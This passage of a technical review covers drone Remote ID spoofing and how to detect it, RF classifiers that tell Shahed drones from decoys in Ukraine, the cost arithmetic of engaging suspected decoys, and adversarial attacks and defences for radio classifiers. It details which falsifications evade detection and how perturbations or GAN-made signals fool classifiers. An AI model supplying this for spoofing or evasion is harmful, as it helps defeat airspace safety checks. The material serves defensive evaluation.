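Veara and colleagues confirmed that a standard phone app could read their broadcasts. They tested attacks only in simulation, with four drones crossing a 40-metre square and using Remote ID to avoid each other. Five phantom drones changed the path of every drone when there was no authentication, but the drones ignored ten phantoms when they used TBRD. The simulated forger could produce a valid chain of keys but could not register its K₀, so the server's record exposed the phantoms. A receiver with no connection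 to the server can tell that a series of messages came from one sender, but it has to wait to find out whether that sender is registered.

Every message also remains unverified for about a second, in which time a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves 15 metres. A TBRD transmitter discards messages that miss their time slot, because if a busy Wi-Fi channel delayed a message until its key was public, anyone could have forged it.

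The larger gap is that most drones do not authenticate their broadcasts. A forger can therefore leave out the authentication code, and the message will look like one from an ordinary compliant drone. A site could reject all unauthenticated messages, but doing so today would exclude almost every genuine drone. Even a TBRD drone goes back to unauthenticated broadcasts when its keys run out, for example if the flight lasts longer than planned.

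Authentication doesn't prove a position either. Dickerson and colleagues note that a drone with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one. A copy of a genuine message, relayed from elsewhere within the same second, could also pass at a receiver that had not heard the original, because the message's key would still be secret. To check a position, the receiver needs a measurement that depends on the transmitter's actual location.

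### What one receiver can learn from signal strength

Every Remote ID receiver already measures signal strength. Dickerson and colleagues use the standard formula for how it falls with distance:

r = β − 10γ · log₁₀(d) + w

Here r is the received power in decibels relative to a milliwatt, and d is the distance in metres. The path-loss exponent γ describes how quickly the signal fades with distance, and is 2 in open space. Shadowing, w, is the random variation that obstacles and reflections cause. The constant β combines the transmit power, the antenna gains and the loss over the first metre. It is unknown at the receiver because Remote ID messages have no field for transmit power.

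Suppose a drone's distance from a receiver increases from 100 to 200 metres. With an exponent of 2, its signal weakens by 20 · log₁₀(200/100), or 6 decibels. The drone declares that its distance increased from 1,000 to 2,000 metres, for which the formula gives the same 6-decibel fall. A signal sent with the same power from the declared distances would be 20 decibels weaker throughout, but a transmitter with 100 times the power would make up the difference exactly. If the transmitter's power is unknown, signal strength can't distinguish the true flight from the declared one. More measurements don't help as long as every declared distance is ten times the true one.

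A second receiver in a different place removes the ambiguity. If it is 300 metres from the first and the drone is flying straight towards it, the true distance to this receiver falls from 200 to 100 metres and the signal rises by 6 decibels. On the declared flight, the drone would move from 700 to 1,700 metres beyond this receiver, so the signal should fall by 7.7 decibels. Changing the assumed transmit power raises or lowers the predictions for both receivers together, so it cannot turn the predicted fall into a rise.

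A drone that varies its transmit power faces the same obstacle. *GhostBuster* (Keizer, Sciancalepore and Oligeri, 2024) shows that a drone can choose a power that makes its signal match a false distance from one receiver at a known place, but no single power setting can match the false distances from several receivers at once. Directional antennas could in principle send a different signal strength to each receiver, but Keizer and colleagues consider this unreliable and impractical on a drone.

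### A test that does not need the transmit power

Dickerson and colleagues (October 2026) turned this reasoning into a statistical test, a form of Rao score test. It first plots received power against the logarithm of the declared distance, for all receivers and messages, and fits a straight line. The line's height gives β and its slope gives γ. If the declared positions are true, only shadowing remains around the line. If they are false, the remainder usually has a pattern. The test measures how much of that pattern a small shift of the declared position, north–south or east–west, would explain:

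T = ‖Qᵀr‖² / σ²

The vector r holds all the measured powers, and σ is the standard deviation of the shadowing. The columns of Q describe the changes that such shifts would cause, after removing anything a different power or exponent could account for.

The distribution of this statistic, T, is known in advance for drones that broadcast truthfully. With two directions of shift, T exceeds a threshold η with probability e^(−η/2), regardless of where the receivers are or how many messages they receive. Setting η to 13.8 gives one false alarm in a thousand tests. Earlier methods need a new simulation at each site to set the threshold.

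In the main simulation, six receivers stood on a ring of 600-metre radius and heard 20 messages in 20 seconds from a passing drone. When the declared position was 200 metres from the true one, the test caught 67% of the falsifications. It flagged 0.99 honest flights per thousand. A more obvious method is to estimate the transmitter's position and measure its distance from the declared one. This caught 1% of the same falsifications, even with ten times as many false alarms allowed. With the power and exponent unknown, position estimates for honest drones could be off by more than two kilometres.

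A larger falsification of position is not always easier to detect. When the declared position is very far away, its distances to the six receivers are almost equal. The straight-line fit can then match most of the real differences in signal strength with an odd power and exponent. Detection was worst when the declared position was moved straight outwards, where no size of falsification reached the target of 90% detection at one false alarm in a thousand.

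Dickerson and colleagues call these falsifications undetectable, which is stronger than their numbers support. By their formulas, an ideal test could reach at most about 81% in that direction, and the Rao test reaches about 25%. The 81% ceiling also assumes that the exponent can take any value. If a drone flies from 100 to 200 metres away but adds 900 metres and declares 1,000 to 1,100, the 6-decibel fall in its signal would require an exponent of 14.5, several times larger than outdoor measurements normally give. By the paper's algebra, a test that ruled out such values would have about nine times as much evidence against a very distant false position. The researchers calculate the same gain from adding a transmit power field to Remote ID, but ruling out those values needs no change to the standard.

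With three receivers, the test can never verify a hovering drone. It also fails for a drone hovering near the centre of the ring of receivers, where the protected building stands, because all the true distances there are equal. The best radius for the ring is about the expected ground distance to the drone. A ring half or twice that size needs 4 to 11 times as many messages.

This assumes that shadowing is independent from one message to the next and that its standard deviation is known. If the standard deviation were 4 decibels instead of the assumed 3.4, the false alarm rate would rise from one to almost seven in a thousand. With a test every 20 seconds, a drone broadcasting its true position would trigger about 1.2 false alarms per hour of flight, rather than 0.2. Shadowing would also not be independent between messages if a building blocked one receiver for a whole minute.

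### Twelve receivers and 364 metres

In GhostBuster, by Keizer and colleagues, each receiver converts signal strength into a distance. The method assumes that the transmit power is known. A central server combines the distances from different groups of receivers into position estimates and compares their median with the declared position. The system raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold learned from genuine flights.

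With 12 receivers and five messages, GhostBuster detected 95% of false positions that were 364 metres from the true one, and it missed more of those that were closer. The paper's abstract reports this as a 95% success rate "up to 364 meters with 12 receivers", but 364 metres is the smallest displacement the system detected reliably, not its maximum range. That figure is for the best of three drones. For the worst, the false position had to be 1,175 metres away. With a single receiver and nine messages, the distance was 2,513 metres for the best drone and more than three kilometres for the worst.

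The difference between the drones comes largely from how quickly their signals faded with distance. Keizer and colleagues used real flights over a Dutch military site and fitted an exponent for this fading, which was 1.35 for the best drone and 0.84 for the drone that did worst with 12 receivers. When a signal fades slowly, a small error in strength becomes a large error in distance. An error of 3.5 decibels changes the estimated distance by a factor of 1.8 at the higher exponent and 2.6 at the lower one. Both exponents are well below 2, the value for open space, so something other than distance, perhaps antenna direction or the drones' power control, may have affected the signal strength.

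The researchers used one sensor's recordings of real flights to simulate what twelve receivers at random places would have measured. They ignored lost messages.

The threshold determines how many genuine drones the system rejects. In the single-receiver simulations, the threshold was the largest error in 1,000 genuine runs, so none of those runs was rejected. A new flight of the same kind would exceed it about once in a thousand decisions. But the largest error comes from a single run, so it can vary widely from one set of runs to another. Three graphs in the paper show thresholds of 294, 350 and 407 metres for the same setup of eight receivers, five messages and equal shadowing. A site would do better to choose an acceptable false rejection rate and estimate the matching threshold from many flights.

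In theory, four receivers are enough to find a transmitter's three coordinates and its power. Webb and colleagues simulated drones that pool their measurements, and found a typical error of 334 metres with four receivers and 72 metres with eight. Their simulation had no reflections or lost messages, so errors in a city would be larger.

Signal strength at ground receivers also indicates little about height, as Dickerson and colleagues note. These checks may therefore accept a phantom whose declared position is directly above the transmitter on the ground.

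### Angle, Doppler and motion

An array of antennas can measure the direction a signal comes from, including its elevation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PLA for Drone RID Frames via Motion Estimation and Consistency Verification*, combined this with several other clues (PLA stands for physical-layer authentication, checking a sender by properties of the signal). Their receiver has an array of 8 by 8 antennas. It estimates the direction from the array and the distance from the signal's strength, which together give a position. It estimates speed from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes:

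f_d = v · f_c · cos θ / c

Here v is the drone's speed, f_c the transmission frequency, θ the angle between the motion and the line to the receiver, and c the speed of light. A drone flying straight at the receiver at 15 metres per second shifts a 2.4-gigahertz signal by 120 hertz. An error of one part per million in the transmitter's clock shifts it by 2,400 hertz, so the receiver has to separate the small, changing shift caused by motion from a much larger, steady shift caused by the clock.

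The system then uses two predictors to estimate where the drone should be now, based on messages it has already accepted. One is a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that extrapolates the motion and corrects itself with each new measurement. The other is a neural network trained on past flights, which is more accurate during spirals and sharp turns. The system gives more weight to whichever has recently been more accurate. It rejects a message if the declared position is too far from the combined prediction, or if the number of transmitting antennas does not match the declared type of drone.

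Li and colleagues compared this with simpler checks, mostly in simulation. The full system did best and frequency shift alone did worst. Signal strength alone did about as well as direction and channel gain together. Comparing the signal-to-noise ratio from one second to the next did better than either, because slow errors cancel out. These middle results matter to a buyer because the simpler checks need only an ordinary receiver, which costs far less than the antenna array needed to measure direction. However, the simulated impostors replayed stolen messages from random places, which makes the signal jump. A drone that added the same false offset to its reported position from take-off would cause no jumps, and the second-to-second comparison would probably miss it.

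The full system needs trusted earlier messages to start from, and a phantom has none. It also rejects any drone whose predicted path enters a no-fly zone, so a genuine drone that strayed into one would fail authentication even if it declared its true position. A site should therefore report false messages and no-fly-zone entries separately. The signal format in the tests resembles DJI's DroneID more than the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth of standard Remote ID, so the processing would need adapting for most other drones.

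Webb and colleagues (July 2026) describe a lighter version of the motion check, which they adopted from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. A Kalman filter predicts the next measurement, and the innovation ν is the difference between what arrives and what the filter predicted. The test scales it by the uncertainty S that the filter expects:

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

NIS stands for normalised innovation squared. If the filter predicts −70 decibels with a standard deviation of 3 and the receiver measures −76, the NIS is (6/3)², or 4. An honest drone's NIS exceeds 3.84 in 5% of measurements and 6.63 in 1%, so this reading would raise an alarm at a threshold of 3.84 but not at 6.63. At one message a second, even the 6.63 threshold would flag an honest drone 36 times an hour if each message were tested separately.

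Their simulations don't show how well this test detects false positions. The researchers triggered the alert by hand after five seconds, because the time a real detector needs depends strongly on where the drones are. With 16 delivery drones, a correct alert reduced close encounters with the drone broadcasting a false position from 2.2 per run to 0.23.

Tests with real radios are only beginning. *Detecting Falsified UAV Telemetry* (Ward, Isaacson and colleagues, September 2026) describes building receivers to combine signal strength, Doppler shift and direction, but the results it cites are from preliminary simulations.

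### Choosing a check and testing it

The rates in this table are not directly comparable, because some apply to a single message and others to a window of several seconds.

| Check | Equipment | Main assumptions | False rejection of genuine drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESLA, as in TBRD | Keys on the drone, a registered phone and a server; ordinary receivers | The drone takes part, clocks agree, the phone is secure | Rare for registered drones; unregistered ones and those out of keys stay unverified |
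| Signal strength, one receiver | One ordinary receiver | Known power and fading | About 1 in 1,000 decisions, at a threshold that catches only lies of two kilometres or more |
| Rao score test | At least four receivers for a hovering drone; six in the main test | Independent shadowing of known size, calibrated receivers | 1 in 1,000 windows of 20 seconds by design; about 7 if shadowing is 4 dB, not 3.4 |
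| GhostBuster | Up to 12 receivers and a server | Known power, genuine flights for calibration | Depends on a threshold that varied from 294 to 407 metres in one setup |
| Angle, Doppler and motion | An array of 64 antennas | Trusted earlier messages | More likely after sharp turns; certain if the predicted path enters a no-fly zone |
| Innovation test | Signal strength readings and a tracking filter | Fixed power, correct estimate of uncertainty | Set by the threshold; 1% per message means 36 alarms an hour |

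A site that already has Remote ID receivers can sensibly start by measuring signal strength at four or more places. This works even on drones that don't support TBRD, at no extra cost. Authentication is worth adding for the site's own drones and for regular visitors, whose operators can register.

A tester can do most of the testing without transmitting a false message. They fly genuine drones around the site with a separate position logger on board, and record the declared positions and the signal strength at every receiver. They use some flights to set the threshold and others to measure how often the check rejects a genuine drone. They then shift the declared positions in the recorded logs by different distances and directions, and count how many of these false positions the check detects. The flights should include hovering, tight turns and passes behind buildings, because a tilted antenna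 or a blocked receiver changes the signal strength in ways the simulations did not model.

Phantom drones need to be tested with a real transmitter, because signals sent from the ground reach the receivers differently from the airborne signals in edited logs. The tester places the transmitter at several points on an authorised range, and in one case has it declare a position directly overhead. In another case, one transmitter should declare several drones at once. If it sends all their signals at the same power, their signal strengths will rise and fall together at every receiver, whatever positions they declare, and a simple comparison between drones may expose them.

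The test report should give separate counts for phantoms and for real drones that broadcast a false position, because both fail the same checks and mistaking a real drone for a phantom is a false dismissal.

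## Deciding whether a drone is real or a decoy

A decoy can pass every check on its position because it is a real aircraft, flying where it appears to be. The defender has to determine whether it carries a warhead. Ukraine's air defences face this problem most nights, though it is rare at civil sites.

Russia launches armed drones of the Iranian-designed Shahed family, which it calls Geran, alongside two much cheaper aircraft, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, an investigation from November 2024, dates the plan to combine them to late 2022. A person familiar with the production told its reporters that the aim was to leave the defender completely unsure whether a weapon or a foam toy was approaching. Yurii Ihnat, spokesman for Ukraine's air force, said that his side saw only a radar point with a speed, direction and altitude, so it had to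 jam or shoot down everything. A soldier who had downed about a dozen drones said that crews find out what is inside a drone only after bringing it down.

A classifier that could tell armed drones from decoys in flight would let crews save interceptors for the armed ones. It would also give crews a reason to let some drones pass, and a few of those might be armed.

### How many are decoys, and what they cost

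In February 2025, Ihnat said decoys made up half the drones in most attacks (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). The share was higher on one night that July, when he counted about 300 Shaheds among 728 drones (UNN). In September, Ukraine's president said nearly half of 810 drones were decoys (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Zelenskyy*). By October, Ihnat's estimate was about 40% (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*).

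Monthly totals are consistent with that last estimate. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) compiles official figures in which armed drones made up 58% of launches in September and October 2025, 62% in November and 60% in December. Large attacks generally contained a higher proportion of decoys, while in some small raids 80% of the drones were armed. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives a decoy share of 35 to 40% for large attacks in the summer of 2026.

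The air force's recent reports no longer show what share of drones are decoys. Ihnat explained in October 2026, in UNN's *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russian jet-powered drones*, that they count Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas together and jet-powered drones separately. The separate count still gives an upper limit. Russia launched roughly 1,900 drones between 22 and 28 November, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds, according to the General Staff figures in UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Decoys therefore made up at most about 40% that week, and probably much less, since some of the remaining drones were ordinary Shaheds. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, also thinks there were few decoys in November, but the author is anonymous and gives no count.

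Frontliner prices a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars and the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500. A Sting therefore costs about as much as a Gerbera, while a $1 million missile costs about 400 times as much.

Cheap interceptors have therefore weakened the financial reason for recognising decoys. UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors destroy every third enemy drone* reports that they accounted for one in three drones shot down by February 2026. But a crew with ten Stings and 30 targets still has to choose which targets to attack. Jet-powered drones also make missiles scarcer. In UNN's *Russia increased its use of jet-powered drones against Ukraine fivefold in July*, Ihnat said that stopping them takes short-range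 missile systems and fighter aircraft, so a missile fired at a Gerbera may be needed later the same night.

### Deception aimed at radar

The decoys' documented deception targets radar. A Parodiya contains a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses an incoming radar wave and sends it back the way it came, so a small aircraft returns a strong echo. Kyiv Post describes a 3D-printed reflector that makes the Parodiya look like a Shahed on radar screens. In November 2024 RBC-Ukraine quoted Ihnat describing it as a "3D-printed ball wrapped in foil". Litnarovych and Frolova's *Inside Russia’s Parodiya Decoy Drone* shows that Ukrainian military intelligence photographed the lenses in wreckage. Maurin says the Gerbera carries one as well.

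The lens transmits nothing, so it has no effect on a passive radio receiver. An RF classifier can distinguish a Gerbera from a Shahed only by what the two transmit, and these accounts describe no attempt to disguise those transmissions. Even so, the two may transmit nearly the same waveform if they carry the same modem. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian forces were using both Gerans and Gerberas with cameras and radio control. A classifier also receives no signal from a drone that flies a programmed route with its radio off.

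Identifying the aircraft correctly would still not show whether it was armed. Ihnat warned in 2025 that Gerberas can carry explosives, and Anokhin notes that some decoys have small munitions. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *WAR & SANCTIONS* (2025) describes another drone, used for scouting and as a decoy, that can carry a warhead of up to 15 kilograms. The Gerbera-2, an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres, followed in November 2026. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that an armed one had turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in mid-September.

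A label such as "Gerbera" might have meant "probably harmless" when someone collected the training data, and something else a year later. Testers should therefore score the type of aircraft and the presence of a warhead separately. Unarmed drones can also be dangerous. Associated Press describes a decoy that uses a live camera to locate Ukrainian air defences and reports their position before it comes down.

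A real attack drone can also carry a decoy. *Russians mount missile decoys on Shahed drones to mislead Ukraine’s air defense* relays a report from Serhii Beskrestnov that some Shaheds now carry imitation R-60 air-to-air missiles. He expects interceptor units to rush at what looks like an important target, and says that telling the fake missiles from real ones is a current priority. Recognising a fake is useful only if the defender then downgrades the missile and not the drone, which may still carry a real warhead. A system with a single "decoy" label could easily lead the defender to dismiss both.

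### How a real drone could pass for a fake

The deceptions described so far make something look more dangerous than it is. An adversary could in principle also cause the opposite error, false dismissal, in three ways.

An armed drone could share the traits of known decoys. The Gerbera-2 is the closest real example. Ukrainian military intelligence describes it as a long-range attack drone but does not claim that Russia expected defenders to ignore it. Manufacturers reuse airframes and modems to save money, so a classifier trained on earlier Gerberas could mistake an armed drone for a decoy even if nobody planned a deception.

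At civil sites, interference could make a genuine Remote ID broadcast fail one of the authenticity checks described above, and staff might then mistake the real drone for a phantom. A failed check should therefore invalidate the drone's claimed identity but not the detection itself.

Repeated false alarms could also teach operators to ignore warnings, but the available evidence is about civilians. Frontliner says that few people now respond to alerts for Shaheds, and *Success rate over 87%* reports that in October 2026 the General Staff was urging the public not to ignore them. Air defence crews have different duties and better information, and they do not seem to have stopped responding. In the November week, Ukraine stopped 91% of its propeller-driven targets, counting Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas together. If crews had been ignoring many suspected decoys, that figure would probably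 be lower, unless officials also count decoys that crash by themselves as stopped.

Maurin argues most directly that deception should target classifiers. In January 2025 he was in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and his side did not know who held a nearby trench. He pretended over the radio to be in it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to check. He concludes that armies should plan such deceptions at every level, and aim them at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as at the enemy commander.

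The episode is evidence about people, and Maurin acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He predicts that a new imitation may work when a system first encounters it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognise the fake. Even then, he suggests, the decoy will have used up some of an analyst's attention or the classifier's capacity. He calls both effects hypotheses.

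Maurin describes decoys that pass for real drones, but a system trained to recognise a decoy's signature also gives an adversary a reason to put that signature on an armed drone. Neither Maurin nor the Ukrainian accounts report any test of a radio classifier on Shaheds and Gerberas, or on an armed drone disguised as a decoy. The error rates in the following example are therefore assumptions.

### Three armed drones among 39

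Suppose an attack consists of 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, the proportions Ihnat gave in October 2025. Suppose also that a classifier labels 5% of the armed drones and 90% of the decoys as decoys. It would then label 39 drones as decoys, and 3 of them (7.7%) would be armed.

Now suppose that deception raises the share of armed drones mistaken for decoys from 5% to 30%. The classifier then dismisses 18 armed drones along with the same 36 decoys, so a third of the 54 dismissed drones are armed. Staff would notice only that the display showed 54 decoys instead of 39. They might not find that suspicious, since the mixture of armed drones and decoys changes from night to night.

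In general, if p is the share of drones that are armed, a the share of armed drones the classifier calls decoys, and b the share of decoys it calls decoys, then

P(armed | "decoy") = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

The answer depends heavily on p, which the classifier's designers do not control. This table applies the same error rates to different attacks, using the official counts from July 2025 and those that Anokhin compiled for December.

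| Attack | Armed share | Armed among those called decoys, without deception (a = 5%) | With deception (a = 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night in July 2025 (728 drones) | 41% | 3.7% | 19% |
| 5–6 December 2025 (653 drones) | 46% | 4.5% | 22% |
| The example above | 60% | 7.7% | 33% |
| A small raid | 80% | 18% | 57% |

Even without deception, the same classifier's "decoy" label is more than twice as likely to be wrong in a small raid as in the example. With deception, most of the drones it labels as decoys in a small raid are armed. A vendor who quotes a single figure for how often the label is right should therefore state the mix of armed drones and decoys that the figure is based on.

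### When to engage a suspected decoy

Whether 7.7% is acceptable depends on what an interceptor costs and what a miss would do. Let q be the probability that a particular drone is armed, H the average harm an armed drone does if nobody engages it, C the cost of engaging, and s the probability that the engagement stops the drone. Leaving the drone alone costs qH on average. Engaging it costs C, plus q(1 − s)H for the times when the attempt fails. Engaging is the cheaper choice when

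C + q(1 − s)H < qH

which simplifies to

q > C / (sH)

If H is assumed to be $10 million, a $1 million missile that works 90% of the time is worth firing when q exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. A $2,500 Sting that works half the time is worth launching when q exceeds 0.05%. A crew with enough Stings should therefore engage all 39 suspected decoys, unless the decoy label is wrong less than once in 2,000 times.

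Under the rule, a crew with only missiles should let the 39 drones pass. The three armed ones would do $30 million of harm on average, while firing at all 39 would cost $39 million plus $3 million in harm when missiles fail, so ignoring them saves $12 million. Under the deception, ignoring the 54 dismissed drones costs $180 million and firing at them costs $72 million. A crew that kept trusting the label would therefore lose $108 million more than one that fired, nine times the $12 million the label had saved.

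A weaker deception could also reverse the decision. With these numbers, ignoring apparent decoys stops being worthwhile once the classifier labels 7.5% of armed drones as decoys, just 2.5 percentage points above the assumed 5%. A tester who observed a 5% rate would need roughly 300 independent examples of armed drones to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 7.5%. Even then, the result would apply only to the variants tested and to conditions without deception.

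The assumed harm, H, matters just as much. If H is $20 million, the missile threshold falls to 5.6% and the crew should fire even when there is no deception. Where a drone could hit a block of flats, few people would accept any dollar figure for H. This helps explain why the soldiers and officials in the Associated Press investigation treated every drone as armed.

C also includes more than the money spent on firing. Associated Press reports that powerful missiles often follow the drones once air defences are exhausted, so the greater loss from firing may be having nothing left to stop them. That possibility raises the threshold for engaging. The threshold is lower if an unarmed drone carries a camera, because leaving that drone alone also does some harm. If h is that harm, the condition for engaging becomes s[qH + (1 − q)h] > C.

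### Which uses of the label are defensible

The label is most useful when there are too few interceptors for every target. Suppose the defender has 60 interceptors for the 100 drones, and for simplicity each one stops its target. Choosing at random would stop 36 armed drones on average. If the crew starts with the drones that the classifier calls armed and moves on to the suspected decoys only when those run out, the results are very different:

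| Rule | Armed drones stopped, without deception | With deception | Interceptors left over, with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Engage suspected decoys last | 56 | 47 | 0 |
| Ignore suspected decoys | 56 | 42 | 14 |

Without deception, ignoring suspected decoys and putting them last work equally well, because the drones called armed use up all the interceptors. Under deception both rules do worse, but the crew that ignores suspected decoys also ends up with 14 unused interceptors while 18 armed drones fly on. Putting suspected decoys last is still better than choosing at random as long as the classifier calls a smaller share of armed drones decoys than it does of actual decoys. In this example, deception would have to raise the false dismissal rate from 5% to above 90% before putting them last became worse than choosing at random.

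The calculation assumes that defenders will deal with every drone before it can do harm. In practice, a drone at the bottom of the list may reach a power station before anyone gets to it, which has the same effect as ignoring it. The order should therefore also depend on how much time remains and what is in the drone's path, and a suspected decoy should move up the list as it approaches something important.

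The label can also guide the choice of weapon. Tymofii Yurkov, co-founder of the Ukrainian company Contra-Drone, told RBC-Ukraine that defenders need to identify decoys but do not have to shoot them down, because jamming can divert those with cheaper, less protected navigation. His company has an interest in jamming, and his estimate of up to 200 fakes for every 100 real Shaheds exceeds any of the air force's figures above. He says jamming can put a drone 20 to 600 metres off its target, depending mostly on the weather. A 20-metre miss is enough for an empty foam decoy, but hardly helps if the classifier has mislabelled an armed drone over a city. It is safer to send cheap interceptors at suspected decoys and save missiles for the rest, provided the interceptors can catch them.

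Ignoring a drone because a classifier labels it a decoy requires much stronger evidence. The defender would need a false dismissal rate measured on current variants, including under attempted deception, and an upper limit on q that stays below the engagement threshold for the attack in progress. No published result for radio classifiers comes close to this. Until one does, a radio classifier's "decoy" label can justify engaging a drone later or by cheaper means, but not ignoring it.

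Crews that make even this limited use of the label should keep checking it against wreckage, which is often the only proof of what a drone carried. At the error rates above, 20 recovered drones that the classifier had called decoys would include one or two armed ones on average, or six or seven if the deception were in use. This check depends on crews continuing to bring down suspected decoys. A crew that stops engaging them will recover fewer intact, and may not learn that the label has become unreliable until one explodes.

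## Making the classifier itself harder to deceive

A developer can change the learned features that perturbations and imitated signals exploit, but retraining cannot teach a radio classifier to tell armed drones from decoys if both send the same signals. The benchmark for a defence is an attack that hid most of a drone's signals from five detectors across a few metres of air, using a signal designed to have a tenth of the drone's power. None of the defences below appears to have been tested publicly against it, and most of the evidence for them comes from classifiers that recognise modulations or individual transmitters.

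The easiest defence is to add random noise to the training data. Gazit and colleagues mixed noise of several strengths into the recordings used to train their drone detectors, and shifted the drones' signals in frequency, to make the data more varied. Their white-box perturbation still cut the detectors' average precision to 0.08 or less.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues, adding a little noise made a modulation classifier more accurate at every attack strength, partly because it enlarged a small training set. Adding more noise made the classifier better at withstanding strong perturbations but worse at withstanding weak ones.

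### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the random noise with the most harmful signal the developer can find. The standard objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, x is a clip, y is its correct label, and the loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. E is the average over the training data. The inner step simulates an attacker by searching for the perturbation δ, within a power limit, that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer step represents the developer's task of adjusting θ to make that worst loss small. Training alternates between the two because a perturbation computed for the old parameters may be harmless to the new ones.

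This objective gives the attacker a new perturbation for every clip, aligned to the exact sample, which no distant transmitter can manage. For a signal that an adversary transmits in a loop, a closer match is

min over θ of max over δ of E[ L(f_θ(x + h∗δ_τ + n), y) ]

Now one perturbation has to work on all the clips. It passes through a radio path h and arrives with an unknown delay τ, and the receiver adds noise n. The average covers all of these.

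Training never comes close to producing a network that withstands every perturbation of a given received power, which would include the transmitted ones, so the choice of training attacks matters. If they all depend on perfect timing, the network loses accuracy on clean signals to resist attacks that nobody can send, and may not learn to resist the ones that survive transmission. The training attacks also need to cover many transmission paths. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, knowing the path mattered more than knowing the signal under attack. A single perturbation computed from 40 earlier signals, with the path known exactly, did more damage than attacks with limited knowledge of the path.

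In an early test, adversarial training made a classifier more resistant to attack without lowering its accuracy on clean signals, but the test was an easy one. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, trained a network to distinguish four modulations. An attack that changes the signal in a single step cut its accuracy from 99.9% to 48.2%. After adversarial training, the network scored 76.6% under attack and still 99.9% on clean signals. The four signals were strong, synthetic and easy to tell apart, and the attack is one of the weakest.

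*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compares adversarial training with a denoiser, a network that cleans each signal before classification, in a harder test with 24 modulations. For adversarial training, the classifier was trained on adversarial examples made with PGD, an attack that raises the classifier's loss in many small steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first three figures for adversarial training were calculated from the relative improvements reported in the paper, and the rest are taken directly from it.

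| Attack | Adversarial training | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 63.5 | 70.0 |
| PGD, weakest setting | at most 35.1 | 42.3 |
| MIM, strongest setting | at most 21.9 | 22.8 |
| DeepFool, strongest setting | 30.2 | 60.1 |
| C&W, strongest setting | 32.1 | 61.3 |

Adversarial training protected only about a third of the signals, even against the attack it had trained on. It also lowered accuracy on clean signals, probably by 17 points or more. That estimate assumes the undefended classifier did at least as well as the denoiser at its gentlest setting, which left 80.4% of clean signals correctly classified. Adversarial training took 14.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 1.2 for the denoiser, because it had to compute new attacks throughout.

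### Cleaning the signal first

The denoiser learns from clean signals alone. During training, Liu and colleagues mix each signal x with random noise ε,

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

and the network learns to recover x from the mixture. In use, they tell the network that the received signal is such a mixture with t = 0.85, and it removes what it takes to be noise. A lower t removes more of the perturbation and more of the signal. At 0.70 only 37.7% of clean signals still got the right label.

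The DeepFool and C&W figures probably make the denoiser look much more effective than it is. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that moves a signal across the classifier's boundary, so almost any later processing may move it back. The paper reports no attack computed through the denoiser, although the denoiser is an ordinary network and an attacker with a copy could include it in the calculation. MIM comes closest to a fair test because its perturbations are designed to carry over to other models. Against MIM, the denoiser's guaranteed advantage falls to a relative 4%, or about one percentage point at the strongest setting.

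*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) presents a defence that cleans only the most misleading samples. The paper compares this defence with adversarial training and smoothing under four standard attacks and finds it more versatile, but a buyer would still want to see it tested against an attack designed to get past the cleaning.

A denoiser might also cause errors at a drone site when there is no attack. It pulls every input towards the signals it learned from, so it could make an unfamiliar drone's signal resemble a known drone or background. None of these results shows whether that happens.

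### Adversarial training for RF fingerprints

Papangelo, Pistilli and colleagues tested adversarial training on a network that identified six software-defined radios of the same model (*Adversarial Machine Learning for Image-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*, January 2024). The network's input was an image of how a transmitter's I and Q samples scatter, rather than a spectrogram. To make each image, the researchers divided the plane of possible I and Q values into a 224 by 224 grid and counted how many of 100,000 samples fell into each cell.

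The network identified all six radios perfectly until it received images generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN). Accuracy then fell below 0.32 for three of them. The radios whose samples varied most over time were the easiest to imitate, because the network had learned to accept more variation from them.

Papangelo and colleagues then added an "adversary" class and trained the network on some of the GAN's images. It rejected more than 99% of the fakes, while its accuracy on genuine radios fell from 1.00 to 0.98. But the test fakes came from the same six generators as the training fakes, so the network may have learned features specific to those generators.

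The retrained network scored 0.81 against small pixel changes at the strongest setting, but only 0.52 for one radio. The paper calls this attack the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's own gradients, but it describes the changes as random. If they were random, a real gradient attack would probably lower the scores further. The radios were connected by cable, and the team altered finished images rather than transmitting altered signals.

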